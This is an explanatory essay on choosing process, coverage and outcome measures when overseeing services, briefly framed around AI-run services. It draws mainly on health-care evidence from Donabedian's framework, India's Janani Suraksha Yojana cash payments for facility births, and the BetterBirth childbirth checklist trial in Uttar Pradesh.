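# Process, coverage and outcome measures for overseeing AI-run services: evidence from health care

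## What process, coverage and outcome measures count

Anyone who oversees a service has to choose what to count. A health ministry can count how many people its clinics reach, how often staff take the right steps, or what happens to patients afterwards. A service often does well on one of these measures and badly on another. Since the 1960s, health researchers have studied when wide reach and correct procedure go with better health.

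Whoever oversees an AI-run service faces the same choice. In such a service, an AI system deals with users or decides their cases, and people supervise at most some of them. Examples include an automated telephone line at a benefits office and a fleet of driverless taxis. The operator can easily report volume, because the software logs every call or trip as it happens. Finding out whether callers got the money they were owed takes much more work, because somebody has to contact them weeks later or match the call logs to records held elsewhere. Clinics have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Quality of Health Care*, a teaching chapter from the US National Institutes of Health, notes that clinical settings do not routinely have the systems needed to collect outcomes, and that patients who did badly may be less likely to answer a survey.

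### Structure, process and outcome

The standard vocabulary comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. His 1966 paper, *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (reprinted as Donabedian, 2005), separated three things an assessor can look at: structure, process and outcome. For example, a clinic might treat high blood pressure in a district where 1,000 adults have the condition.

Structure covers the setting and equipment, including whether the clinic has working blood pressure cuffs, drugs in stock and a qualified nurse. Process is what the staff do, and a process measure counts how often they carry out a recommended step, such as prescribing a suitable drug to a patient whose blood pressure is too high. An outcome measure counts what happens to the patients, which here means strokes, heart attacks, deaths and injuries from the drugs.

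Blood pressure is hard to classify as a process or outcome measure. Donabedian described care as a chain in which each end is the means to a further end. For example, a prescription lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure prevents strokes. He classed the middle links as process, whereas NIH calls them intermediate outcomes. An intermediate result becomes a surrogate when an overseer uses it in place of the outcome that matters. The clinic might report the share of patients whose blood pressure is under control and never count strokes. That is reasonable only if better control leads to fewer strokes. There is good evidence that it does, but many other surrogates still lack such evidence.

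Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of medical care, since hardly anyone disputes that survival and recovery are worth having. But he recognized that outcomes are hard to use because some take decades to appear, many things besides medical care affect them, and a bad result does not show where the fault lies. He thought judgments of process were less final but closer to the question of whether doctors were practising medicine properly. Structure is easy to inspect, but its connection to process and outcomes is often poorly established.

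Process is also hard to assess because assessors mostly learn about it from records. Donabedian asked whether they were then rating the care or the record. In one hospital he cites, the pathologist had reported hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining, in 60 to 65% of the tissue samples from one operation. The researcher Lembcke put the true figure at 5 to 8%. An auditor who relied on the pathologist's reports would have judged the doctors' decisions against a diagnosis that was mostly wrong. This problem is more worrying when the system that does the work also writes the record of it, as AI systems often do.

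### Coverage and effective coverage

Donabedian's paper dealt with the interaction between doctor and patient, and deliberately left out how well care reaches a community. The blood pressure clinic could do well on all his headings while most of the 1,000 adults who need it never attend. Coverage is the share of people in need whom a service reaches, whatever the quality of their care. Unlike volume, it has a denominator. Calculating coverage from a clinic's report of 5,000 visits would also require knowing how many people needed to come and how many of the visits were repeat visits.

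Effective coverage is the share of people in need who receive the service at a quality that can benefit them. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era*, a 2018 report by a Lancet Global Health commission, uses nearly the same definition and adds that the care must be timely. The commission argues that coverage figures without quality overstate how well a health system is doing. Its evidence includes a finding from India: people who lived near well-resourced hospitals were less likely to die of acute abdominal conditions, while access to lower-quality hospitals had no such association. (Places with good hospitals may differ in other ways too, so this is suggestive only.)

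The meaning of "effective coverage" is not settled. In *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition*, Amouzou, Leslie and colleagues (2019) reserve the term for people who gain health from a service, and call the looser idea quality-adjusted coverage. They describe a cascade of steps at which a health system can lose people. In the blood pressure clinic's district, some of the 1,000 never visit, and some visit on a day when there are no drugs. Others see a nurse who fails to treat them or prescribes the wrong dose. Some get the right pills but stop taking them, and a few take every pill and still have a stroke.

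Across the maternal, child health and nutrition services that Amouzou and colleagues reviewed, quality-adjusted coverage averaged 10 to 38 percentage points below simple coverage, depending on the service. This range is only a rough guide because the underlying studies defined quality in many different ways. An expert group convened by the World Health Organization and UNICEF has since recommended a cascade of this kind, with health gain as the last step. *A rapid systematic review and evidence synthesis of effective coverage measures* notes that measuring this step works best where the gain follows directly from the treatment. For other services, the share of people who received good care may be the last step anyone can measure.

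### From reach to benefit

The steps combine by multiplication:

people who benefit = people in need × share reached × share treated correctly × effect of correct treatment

The "share treated correctly" is a share of those reached, and the "effect" is the fraction of correctly treated people who are better off because of the treatment. Effective coverage is the share reached multiplied by the share treated correctly.

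*Effective coverage as a new approach to health system performance assessment* (Jannati, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2018) gives a shorter version, in which effective coverage equals use divided by need, multiplied by quality. Quality is the health gain a programme delivers as a fraction of the most it could deliver. In the paper's example, a measles vaccine could cut cases by 90% but cuts them by only 45% because of refrigeration failures and other problems. Quality is then 50%, so a programme that vaccinated every child would have an effective coverage of 50%.

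Suppose an outreach campaign brings many more people to the blood pressure clinic, the nurses are rushed, and the quality of treatment drops. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Before the campaign | After the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share reached (coverage) | 60% | 90% |
| People reached | 600 | 900 |
| Share of those reached who get correct treatment | 50% | 30% |
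| People treated correctly | 300 | 270 |
| Effective coverage | 30% | 27% |
| People reached but not treated correctly | 300 | 630 |

Coverage has risen by half, but the number of people treated correctly has fallen by a tenth. The benefit falls by the same proportion however effective the drug is. If correct treatment prevents a stroke in one patient in 20, the clinic used to prevent 15 strokes and now prevents 13 or 14. To prevent as many strokes as before at 90% coverage, it would have to treat a third of its patients correctly. The formula may make the campaign look better than it was, because it leaves out any harm to the 630 people who came and got the wrong treatment. It also assumes that newcomers stand to gain as much as the earlier patients did, when they might gain more or less.

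A process measure on its own can mislead just as badly. If the clinic turned away complicated patients, reached only 30% of those in need and correctly treated 80% of the people it reached, its process score would look excellent. But it would treat only 240 people correctly, fewer than in either column of the table.

Several things can break the chain, or break an overseer's view of it:

- The recommended step may not cause the benefit, in which case perfect performance of it helps nobody.
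- Staff may deliver a useful step late, carelessly or in a weaker form than the one that worked in trials.
- Confounding, a misleading link between two things that a third thing causes, can flatter a step, as when easier patients get both better-documented care and better results.
- A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands in for stays where it was.
- Staff can game a measure, raising the score without improving what it stands for, and *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice* describes staff disputing or altering figures and nudging patients into more severe categories.

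### What each kind of measure can detect

*Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (Mant, 2001) sets out what an overseer gains and loses by counting outcomes directly. If the blood pressure clinic's patients have more strokes than those of a clinic across town, its care may be worse. But its patients may also have been older and sicker to start with (a difference in "case mix"), the clinic may be better at recording strokes, or it may have had an unlucky year. Nutrition, poverty and other conditions outside the clinic also affect how many patients have strokes. Risk adjustment, a statistical correction for how ill people were or how difficult their cases were to begin with, can account for some of these differences if somebody recorded them.

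Process measures avoid much of that trouble. They measure care directly and respond more to differences in its quality. Mant observed that they miss anything hard to write down as a step, such as a surgeon's skill, which outcomes do capture. He concluded that improving outcome measures is worth the effort only where differences in care are likely to produce sizeable differences in health and the outcome is common enough for real differences to show up. Baker and Chassin (2017), in *Holding Providers Accountable for Health Care Outcomes*, similarly require that providers be able to influence the outcome substantially and that the statistics be able to adjust for differences between providers' patients.

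How common an outcome is (its event rate) matters more than people tend to expect. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, compared two imaginary hospitals that each admit 450 heart attack patients a year. The patients are identical, so no risk adjustment is needed. One hospital uses none of four treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and 30% of its patients die. With full use of the treatments, about 14% would die. If the second hospital uses them enough to bring deaths down to 25%, an overseer needs three years of data on deaths, or 1,350 patients per hospital, to tell the two apart reliably. An overseer who checked which patients got the treatments could detect the difference after 27 patients per hospital. If the death rates were 30% and 29%, detecting the difference would take 73 years with data on deaths and four months with process data.

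The comparison favours process measures because one of the hospitals starts from zero use, which makes any difference in treatment easy to see. The calculation also omits everything that trials had not tested, including the skill of the resuscitation team. Mant and Hicks acknowledge this omission and say that monitoring a process is inappropriate when no evidence connects it to better outcomes.

Hospitals that score well on a proven step often have no fewer deaths than low-scoring ones, or only slightly fewer. Parast, Doyle and colleagues (2015), in *Challenges in Assessing the Process–Outcome Link in Practice*, explain why this is weaker evidence against such measures than it seems. Their main example is the beta blocker, a heart drug. In trials, giving it after a heart attack cut deaths by 1.2 percentage points. In 2004 a low-scoring American hospital gave it to 87% of eligible patients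 and a high-scoring one to 97%. That gap is a tenth of patients, so the expected difference in deaths is a tenth of 1.2 points, or 0.12 points. If about 10% of patients die, detecting a difference that small would take nearly a million patients in each hospital by the usual sample-size formula, compared with a little over a hundred to detect the difference in prescribing.

Comparing patients rather than hospitals has other problems. Once nearly everyone gets beta blockers, the few patients who don't are unusual, and some have good medical reasons that the measure's rules don't cover. Older and sicker patients are also less likely to get the drug and more likely to die, which makes it look more effective than it is. Parast and colleagues simulated a hidden characteristic of this sort that changed the odds of both treatment and death by a factor of 1.5. The chance of finding a link where none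 existed rose from 5% to 13%, and the chance of detecting a real one fell from 86% to 53%.

The definition of a measure can change. One American hospital measure was revised eight times in a few years. After one revision, 4,000 fewer patients a month counted as eligible. The death rate among those who got the recommended care rose from 26% to 30%, probably because the new rules excluded lower-risk patients.

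Researchers still disagree about whether overseers should put process or outcomes first. Process measures make up the majority of most measurement frameworks, according to the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *Measuring healthcare quality* (2019). According to the same chapter, a clinic that wants to improve can use rough figures because they only start a discussion, but a regulator that might withdraw a licence needs to be confident that a difference is real and that the provider caused it.

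Parast and colleagues conclude that one observational study that finds no link is unlikely to outweigh a series of randomised trials that found one. That seems right for a step like giving a beta blocker, which is simple and was tested in large trials. The argument is much weaker for steps that never had such trials, and NIH concedes that evidence is lacking for many of the specific things clinicians do. It is also weaker for complicated steps, which staff can record in full but carry out only in part.

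## India's cash payments for giving birth in a health facility

In April 2005 India's government began paying women to give birth in a health facility instead of at home. The scheme, Janani Suraksha Yojana (roughly "safe motherhood scheme"), became one of the largest cash programmes for health in the world. It rewarded coverage alone, because a woman received the money for giving birth in a facility, whatever care she got there.

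*Financial Incentives in Health* (Powell-Jackson, Mazumdar and Mills, 2015) reports that women in the ten states the government classed as low-performing could get 1,400 rupees ($31) in rural areas and 1,000 rupees ($22) in towns. A birth in a public facility had cost families about $25 on average in 2004. Other states paid roughly half as much, mostly to women from poor households or disadvantaged castes and tribes. Village health workers earned up to 600 rupees for each woman they brought in to give birth. *Incentivizing Demand for Supply-Constrained Care* (Andrew and Vera-Hernández, 2020) notes that the facilities got no extra money for the additional births.

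Randive, Diwan and De Costa (2013), in *India's Conditional Cash Transfer Programme (the JSY) to Promote Institutional Birth*, describe why officials expected the payments to reduce deaths. From 1992 to 2004 the government had concentrated on improving facilities, but the share of births in them rose only from 26% to 41%. Officials decided that too few women were coming, partly because they couldn't afford to. They reasoned that cash would bring more women in, skilled attendants would be present at more births, and fewer mothers and babies would die. The last step seemed plausible because simple medical procedures can prevent most deaths in childbirth, but it assumed that the facilities had staff who could carry them out.

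### How far facility births rose

The number of women paid rose from 0.74 million in 2005–06 to 8.43 million in 2008–09, according to Paul (2010). Randive and colleagues found that the share of births in facilities rose from 20% to 49% in five years in nine of the low-performing states. Coffey (2019) reports in *The association between neonatal death and facility birth in regions of India* that the share across India doubled from about 40% in 2005 to 80% in 2015.

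Researchers disagree about how much of this rise the payments caused. Lim and colleagues, who published the first national evaluation in *The Lancet* in 2010, estimated an effect of 44 to 49 percentage points. Powell-Jackson and colleagues estimated about 8 points in the districts that ran the scheme most fully. Most of the gap arises because Lim and colleagues' main methods compared women who got the cash with similar women who didn't. Women got the cash because they had given birth in a facility, so nearly all recipients would have had facility births even if the payments had no effect.

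Powell-Jackson and colleagues instead tested whether facility births grew faster in districts where a larger share of the women giving birth in public facilities received the payment. They estimated that the scheme produced 710,000 extra facility births in 2007–08, or about one for every ten women paid. Because most of the money went to women who would have given birth in a facility anyway, the scheme spent $292 per extra facility birth. Some of the increase in public facility births came from women who would otherwise have used private facilities.

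The effect probably grew with time. Andrew and Vera-Hernández also found an average rise of about 8 points among rural women, but the rise reached about 20 points after the scheme had run in a district for two years.

Official coverage figures were unreliable. In *An assessment of the impact of the JSY cash transfer program*, Ng, Misra and colleagues (2014) found that the health department of Madhya Pradesh, a large central state, reported far more facility births than a household survey did. They multiplied the department's figures by a correction factor, which averaged 0.61, to match the survey.

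### Whether fewer newborns died

Newborn deaths (within 28 days of birth) fell from 33 per 1,000 live births in the years before the scheme to 27 in its first three years. This drop is weak evidence of the payments' effect, because other things were changing too. For example, Exemplars in Global Health points to falling fertility, which may have meant fewer births among very young mothers and mothers of many children, whose babies face higher risks.

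The table compares the main studies. Perinatal deaths are stillbirths plus deaths in the first week of life. Lim and colleagues' figures come from the review *Social Assistance Programs and Birth Outcomes*.

| Study | What it compared | Finding on deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, two methods | Births with and without the payment | Perinatal deaths down 3.7 to 4.1 per 1,000 pregnancies; newborn deaths down 2.3 to 2.4 per 1,000 live births |
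| Lim and colleagues, third method | Districts over time | No significant effect |
| Powell-Jackson and colleagues | 587 districts over time, 2001–2008 | Newborn deaths down 2.7 to 3.1 per 1,000, not significant at the usual 5% level |
| Andrew and Vera-Hernández | Rural births before and after the scheme reached each of 256 districts | No average effect on perinatal deaths; up 9 per 1,000 where hospital capacity was low |
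| Coffey | Home and facility births in the same village or neighbourhood, 2015–16 survey | About 7 fewer newborn deaths per 1,000 facility births outside Uttar Pradesh and Bihar; no clear difference in those two states |
| Randive and colleagues | 284 districts at one point in time | No significant link between facility births and maternal deaths |
| Ng and colleagues | 50 districts of Madhya Pradesh, 2005–2010 | No significant link between paid births and maternal deaths |

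Carvalho and Rokicki (2015), in *The impact of India's JSY conditional cash transfer programme*, repeated Lim and colleagues' matching analysis and got nearly the same national results, with wide differences between states. This supports the original calculations but doesn't remove the confounding. A family that gets to a facility and collects the payment may be better organised, or live nearer a good road, than a family that looks identical in the survey but did neither.

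The district comparison deals better with this problem, although districts that adopted the scheme early may also have been trying harder in other ways. Using it, Powell-Jackson and colleagues found "no strong evidence" of fewer newborn deaths, but their estimate is about as large as Lim and colleagues' and has a wider margin of error. They could rule out only a reduction of more than 5.9 deaths per 1,000.

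Some arithmetic suggests that their study had little chance of detecting a realistic benefit. In the districts that ran the scheme most fully, it moved about 80 births in every 1,000 into facilities. At the average risk of the time, two or three of those 80 babies would have died within a month. To lower the district's death rate by 2.7 per 1,000, the facilities would have had to save all of them. If they had prevented a third of those deaths, which would be a considerable achievement, the rate would have fallen by about 0.8 per 1,000. The study's standard error was 1.7. (The sums would look better if the women who moved were at unusually high risk, or if the scheme helped other babies too.)

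Later studies are also divided. Kumar and Lal (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Incentivizing Public Services*, added urban mothers to the analysis and again found no fall in perinatal deaths. Pokhriyal (2020) used the scheme's eligibility rules to estimate its impact and reports a modest effect on child mortality.

Coffey's result is the most encouraging, but it concerns facility birth and only indirectly the payments. Comparing neighbours removes many differences between places, but not all the differences between families. Women whose labour goes wrong may also rush to a facility too late, which makes facilities look worse than they are. In eastern India, the share of births in facilities rose by about 41 percentage points in a decade. Coffey's estimate for the region implies that this rise prevented about 3 newborn deaths per 1,000 births, while the actual fall was 16 per 1,000. So even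 if the estimate is right, facility birth explains less than a fifth of the improvement. At the same rate, the 8-point rise in the early years would have prevented about half a death per 1,000, far too few for the early surveys to detect.

In Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, however, which account for 43% of India's newborn deaths, Coffey found no sign that babies born in facilities were safer than babies born at home.

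### Whether fewer mothers died

Reducing maternal deaths was a central aim of the scheme, but there is even less evidence about its effect on them. In the nine states about 3 mothers died per 1,000 births, roughly a tenth of the newborn death rate, so even very large surveys record few cases. Lim and colleagues detected no effect, and IHME, the research institute that publicised their study, said the data were insufficient to tell whether there was one. Estimating the effect on maternal mortality was an objective of the government's own evaluation, but Ved, Sundararaman and colleagues (2012) say in *Program evaluation of the Janani Suraksha Yojna* that they did not attempt it.

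Randive and colleagues found no clear link between more facility births and fewer maternal deaths across districts, but this is weaker evidence against a benefit than it first appears. In their model, each extra percentage point of facility births went with between 0.10 fewer and 0.68 more maternal deaths per 100,000 births. If that range were right and the link causal, a rise of 30 points would prevent at most 3 deaths per 100,000, where the average was 314. But the range is probably too narrow, because the survey produced one death rate for each group of three to five neighbouring districts, and the analysis assigned that rate to every district in the group. Districts with more caesareans also had more maternal deaths, which hints at differences between districts that the model missed. And a comparison at a single date can't show what happened within a district as more women gave birth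 in facilities.

Ng and colleagues followed districts over time. They estimated that maternal deaths in Madhya Pradesh fell by 12% between 2005 and 2010, while the share of births in facilities rose from 24% to 56%. Deaths did not fall detectably faster where the scheme paid for more births. But this result was uncertain, and paying for all births rather than none could have meant anything from a 36% fall in maternal deaths to a 7% rise.

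The scheme may have saved mothers' lives, but the studies found no fall in deaths large enough to attribute to the enormous rise in coverage.

### Between arrival and outcome

Many of the facilities could not handle emergencies. Andrew and Vera-Hernández found that two years before the launch, only 37% of districts in the target states had enough beds in their hospitals and larger health centres by the government's standards, 41% had enough doctors and 17% had enough nurses and midwives. Most of the new births went to health centres below the level of the district hospital. Powell-Jackson and colleagues cite survey figures showing that 18% of the larger community health centres offered caesareans and fewer than 10% could store blood.

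*Programme Evaluation of the Janani Suraksha Yojana* (2011), by NHSRC, the health ministry's technical support body, found that only 852 of the 5,830 facilities that should have been handling births in 21 districts did so. About 12% of the women surveyed had complications. They were often referred from one facility to another, losing time and money, before they reached one that could treat them. Transport was harder to get for complications than for normal births. Families spent about 1,400 to 1,600 rupees of their own money on a facility birth, including transport, which used up the whole payment. In some districts, as many as 55% of women never got paid.

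Leaving the facility early was another risk for mothers and babies. About half of the newborn deaths in the surveys happened within a day of birth, when a nurse might still notice a baby struggling to breathe or a mother bleeding. The scheme paid for the birth but not for care afterwards, so a woman who went home within hours counted the same as one who stayed two days. Some districts refused to pay unless she stayed 48 hours, and NHSRC lists that rule among the causes of missing and late payments.

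Kumar and Lal found that private facilities were generally safer than public ones, and that the payments also led some high-risk mothers to switch from private to public facilities. Among poor, high-risk women, the chance of giving birth in a private facility fell by 19%. As public facilities became crowded, richer women left for private ones.

The scheme may have increased deaths among babies by crowding health facilities. Andrew and Vera-Hernández estimate that where hospital capacity was below the median, births per facility rose from 1.9 to 4.8 a day and perinatal deaths rose by 9 per 1,000 births, or about a quarter. The margin of error runs from roughly 1 to 17. The scheme moved about 77 births per 1,000 into facilities in these districts, so 9 extra deaths would mean one for every eight or nine births moved, which is too many for the moved births alone to explain. If the estimate is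 near the truth, some of the harm probably fell on women who would have come anyway and now shared the same staff with many more patients. In the version published in 2024, they add that complicated births suffered most and that care after birth got worse. In an earlier version, they also found that the share of children up to date with their vaccinations fell by 2 percentage points, perhaps because staff had less time for routine work.

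There is only suggestive evidence that improving poor health facilities saves lives. In northern Karnataka, nurse mentors coached staff at primary health centres from 2012 to 2015. *Potential contributions of an on-site nurse mentoring program on neonatal mortality reductions* reports that newborn deaths in the mentored centres fell from 29 to 9 per 1,000, with no significant fall elsewhere. The numbers were small, and the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.09). A trial of a childbirth checklist in Uttar Pradesh found no fall in deaths.

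### What the coverage figure could and could not show

The payments changed where women gave birth, and Powell-Jackson and colleagues found the largest response among poorer women and women with no schooling. Mothers in districts that ran the scheme fully were also about 7 percentage points more likely to start breastfeeding within an hour of birth, although the scheme did not pay them to do so. A less welcome effect was that slightly more women became pregnant. Mishra and Vellakkal (2026), in *Conditional cash incentives, community health workers*, estimate that the cash and the village health workers together raised by 5 percentage points the share of women who completed the full sequence of check-ups, facility birth, aftercare and child vaccination. The gains in that study were larger among richer and more educated women.

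The coverage figure did not show which districts were safe and which were dangerous. In Andrew and Vera-Hernández's data, facility births rose by 7.7 percentage points where hospital capacity was low and by 7.9 points where it was high, but babies' chances of survival worsened in the low-capacity group and stayed the same in the other. A ministry that tracked only coverage would have recorded the same success in both. Effective coverage would have been more informative, but few districts had the data on quality of care that it requires.

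In 2003, before the first payment, the government surveyed beds, doctors and nurses. These simple counts predicted where the scheme would later do harm, although Donabedian thought the connection between such structure measures and outcomes was poorly established. The counts for hospitals and larger health centres were predictive, but those for small primary clinics were not. This makes sense if the deaths came from emergencies that a small clinic could not have handled.

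## A childbirth checklist that changed practice but not deaths

India's cash payments brought many more women into health facilities, but staff there often skipped basic steps such as washing their hands. The BetterBirth trial tested whether a checklist and coaching would get staff in the state of Uttar Pradesh to follow these steps more often, and whether fewer mothers and babies would die as a result.

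The World Health Organization's childbirth checklist lists 28 practices aimed at the most common causes of avoidable death in childbirth. Staff go through it when a woman arrives, just before she starts pushing, within an hour of the birth and before she goes home. Semrau, Kodkany and colleagues (2017) matched 120 government facilities into 60 pairs by location, staffing and number of births, then randomly chose one facility in each pair to receive the programme. For eight months, nurses from outside the facility made day-long visits, twice a week at first and monthly by the end. They encouraged birth attendants to use the checklist and helped them deal with obstacles. The programme provided paper checklists but no clinical training, drugs, equipment or money.

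The team measured process and outcomes separately. Independent nurses watched daytime births in 15 of the pairs two months after the programme began and again at twelve months, four months after coaching had ended. They recorded whether staff carried out 18 practices that every birth should include. A call centre telephoned families to find out what had happened to the women and babies, and field workers visited those who didn't answer. The callers did not know which facilities had received coaching. The calls and visits produced results for 99.7% of the 157,689 women who enrolled.

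### More steps, same deaths

Coaching changed what staff did, and part of the change lasted after the coaches left. The table shows the overall score and some of the practices it includes. Oxytocin given right after birth reduces bleeding.

| | Coached, 2 months | Not coached, 2 months | Coached, 12 months | Not coached, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the 18 practices | 73% | 42% | 62% | 44% |
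| Mother's blood pressure taken | 68% | 7% | 38% | 3% |
| Proper hand hygiene | 35% | 1% | 12% | 1% |
| Oxytocin within a minute of birth | 79% | 20% | 54% | 15% |
| Clean towel ready | 84% | 15% | 71% | 30% |
| Breastfeeding started within an hour | 70% | 4% | 37% | 5% |
| Skin-to-skin contact kept up for an hour | 19% | under 1% | 5% | 0% |

The main outcome measure combined stillbirths, newborn deaths, mothers' deaths and severe complications in the week after birth. At least one of these happened in 15.1% of births in coached facilities and 15.3% in the others. About three quarters of the women counted in this measure had complications that they or their families reported, usually by telephone, and mistakes in those reports could hide a real difference. Deaths are harder to misreport, but death rates were also similar. Perinatal deaths occurred in 4.8% of births in coached facilities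 and 4.7% in the others, and 78 mothers died in the coached group and 71 in the other.

The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Semrau and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a 9% reduction in the combined outcome. That looks too optimistic, because their confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase. A trial with an interval that wide has an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 22%, by the usual formula. Event rates differed up to tenfold between facilities, which makes even a very large trial imprecise. For perinatal deaths alone, the interval excludes a reduction of more than 11%.

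The adherence score also makes the care look better than it was. An average birth in an uncoached facility included 7.5 of the 18 practices. About 6.5 of these came from seven items: a companion for the mother (counted twice), a cord tie, suction device, resuscitation bag and clean blade within reach, and weighing the baby. Coaching added 5.6 practices per birth at two months. Based on the figures for each practice, roughly 1.2 of these were towels and pads, and another 1.8 were weighing babies and taking temperatures and blood pressure. Only about 2.5 were practices that can directly protect a mother or baby, namely hand hygiene, oxytocin, skin-to-skin contact and breastfeeding.

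Measuring a woman's blood pressure helps her only if somebody acts on the result. Magnesium sulphate prevents and treats the seizures that dangerously high blood pressure can cause in pregnancy. At two months, observers in the coached facilities saw staff measure the blood pressure of 854 women and give magnesium sulphate to one. In the uncoached facilities, they saw staff measure it for 89 women and give the drug to three. Some of the women with high readings may have gone to other hospitals for treatment, but referrals did not differ significantly between the two groups of facilities.

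The coaching records were misleading in a similar way. Coaches made 42 of the 43 planned visits to the average facility. Barnhart, Spiegelman and colleagues (2020) found in *Coaching Intensity, Adherence to Essential Birth Practices, and Health Outcomes* that these visits reached the average birth attendant only ten times, and a third of attendants fewer than five times. Where coaching was more frequent, staff carried out more of the practices, but mothers and babies generally did no better.

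### Practices that predicted deaths

*Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?* (Semrau, Miller and colleagues, 2020) pooled 3,274 observed births from coached and uncoached facilities and linked what staff did at each birth to what happened to the baby in the following week. There were 166 perinatal deaths, and they were less common at births where staff followed more of the practices.

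Each extra practice, out of the 13 that apply even when a baby is stillborn, was associated with an odds ratio of 0.82 for perinatal death, which means roughly 18% fewer deaths when deaths are this uncommon. For babies born alive, each extra practice out of the full 18 was associated with an odds ratio of 0.78 for death in the first week. The links were stronger for direct care (0.73 for perinatal death and 0.67 for newborn death) than for laying out supplies (0.88 and 0.95, neither clearly different from 1).

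These results seem to contradict the trial. Staff in coached facilities carried out 5.6 more practices per birth at two months and 3.2 more at twelve months. If each practice cut the odds of a newborn's death by 22%, coached facilities should have had roughly 55% to 75% fewer newborn deaths. They had 10% more, which could easily be chance, but the confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 5%. Observers may have seen better care than usual, so the true gap in practices could have been smaller. Yet even one extra practice per birth would imply a 22% reduction. Most of the link between practices and deaths in the observed births must therefore have some other explanation.

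Weighing the baby shows one way such a link can arise. Among babies whom staff weighed, 21 per 1,000 died in the first week, compared with 61 per 1,000 among those they didn't weigh. No one expects weighing itself to save lives. Staff generally don't weigh a baby who dies shortly after birth, so the death causes the missing step. This reverse causation may affect other practices too. Babies who started breastfeeding within an hour also died less often (18 per 1,000 against 30), which Semrau and colleagues consider a plausible benefit. But a baby who is struggling to breathe can't feed well, and staff who are trying to revive a baby won't start breastfeeding.

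Reverse causation is less plausible for steps that come before the birth, but confounding is a bigger worry there. Half of the women gave birth within two hours of arriving. A woman who arrives late in labour with complications may be at higher risk and also leave staff little time for the checklist. Well-run facilities may carry out more of the practices and also do many other things better, such as noticing danger sooner. Semrau and colleagues acknowledge a strong possibility that the count of practices was partly a proxy for such factors.

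### Predicting deaths and preventing them

The correlation and the trial result can both be right, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. Suppose half the facilities are well run and half are badly run, and coaching adds four practices at every facility without affecting deaths.

| Type of facility | Practices per birth | Perinatal deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| Badly run, not coached | 6 | 60 |
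| Well run, not coached | 10 | 30 |
| Badly run, coached | 10 | 60 |
| Well run, coached | 14 | 30 |

If each row has the same number of births, pooling the rows gives 60 deaths per 1,000 births with six practices, 45 with ten and 30 with fourteen. Every practice would appear to save lives. But the coached and uncoached groups both average 45, so a trial would correctly find no effect from coaching. The correlation compares facilities that differ in how well they are run, whereas random assignment gives each group a similar mix of well-run and badly run facilities. The real data resemble the example in that Semrau and colleagues found no sign that the link between practices and deaths differed between coached and uncoached births.

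The usefulness of a measure like this depends on what an overseer does with it. An inspector with time to visit only a few facilities could reasonably start with those that carry out the fewest practices, because more babies die at births where fewer practices are carried out, whatever the reason. A ministry that coaches or pays staff to raise the count needs stronger evidence that shows raising it prevents deaths. Efforts to raise the count can also make it less useful to the inspector, because a facility with ten practices in the table could be either a well-run one that was not coached or a badly run one that was.

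Each practice has separate evidence behind it, dating back to the 1800s for clean hands, so the trial's report strongly rejects the conclusion that the practices are worthless. Some of them could not have reduced deaths among babies anyway. Oxytocin after the birth, for example, protects the mother, and mothers' deaths were too rare for the trial to detect anything but a very large change. Reported heavy bleeding was slightly less common in coached facilities (7.2% against 7.6%), but this could be chance.

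Another possibility is that deaths fall only when staff carry out nearly all of the practices. Fewer than a fifth of the observed births included more than 85% of them, and these births had the lowest death rates. Semrau and colleagues note that programmes in Namibia and in the Indian states of Rajasthan and Karnataka passed 85% and reported large falls in stillbirths and deaths in facilities. The idea is worth testing, but the pattern in Uttar Pradesh supports it only weakly. Births at which staff did nearly everything were probably calmer than average and in better-run facilities, so confounding would produce the same pattern.

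It is also unclear what made some facilities so much safer than others. *Unpacking the null* (Delaney, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined whether 30 characteristics of the facilities and their districts were related to perinatal death rates. Only three clearly were: women's literacy in the district, location in the central region and the facility's past newborn deaths. Staff numbers and supplies were not clearly related to death rates. Coaching may have worked in one group, the third of facilities with the fewest births. During the period of most intensive coaching, perinatal deaths in that group were an estimated 17 per 1,000 with coaching and 38 without.

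Staff in quiet facilities may have had time to learn new habits. That would fit the signs that India's cash payments did harm where they crowded hospitals. But Delaney and colleagues looked for this result only after the trial had failed, and it disappeared once coaching became less frequent. They also left out women and babies whom staff had referred elsewhere. If coached staff referred more of the riskiest cases, the death rate among the rest would fall even if coaching saved no one.

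Reminding staff may not be enough when a facility can't treat emergencies. Delaney and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of births in the facilities were caesareans, and that a meaningful fall in deaths may be unrealistic in such a setting. *A multi-faceted hospital-based intervention for intrapartum care in sub-Saharan Africa* reports better results from a broader programme, with the odds of stillbirth or death within 24 hours falling by 22% in a trial in 16 hospitals. Checklist researchers and WHO staff had already conceded in *The WHO safe childbirth checklist after 5 years* (Molina, Bobanski and colleagues, 2022) that the checklist alone does not drive safety and quality.

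### Fewer stillbirths while observers were present

A newer analysis, *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices* (Kaplan, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), has reopened the question of whether the checklist saves lives. It pooled BetterBirth with two smaller randomised trials in Indonesia and Pakistan, covering 169,511 births, more than nine in ten of them from BetterBirth. Across all the births, there was no significant difference in deaths. But in the facilities and months in which observers recorded care, checklist facilities had 9.8 fewer stillbirths per 1,000 births (confidence interval 1.1 to 18.5 fewer).

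The figure of 9.8 is an "intention-to-treat" estimate. It compares all births in facilities that the trials randomly assigned to the checklist with all births in the other facilities, whether or not staff used the checklist. Keeping the randomly assigned groups makes the comparison fair, but it also dilutes any benefit because staff often didn't use the checklist. Observers saw staff use it at 60% of births in the Indian checklist facilities, 54% in Pakistan and 36% in Indonesia.

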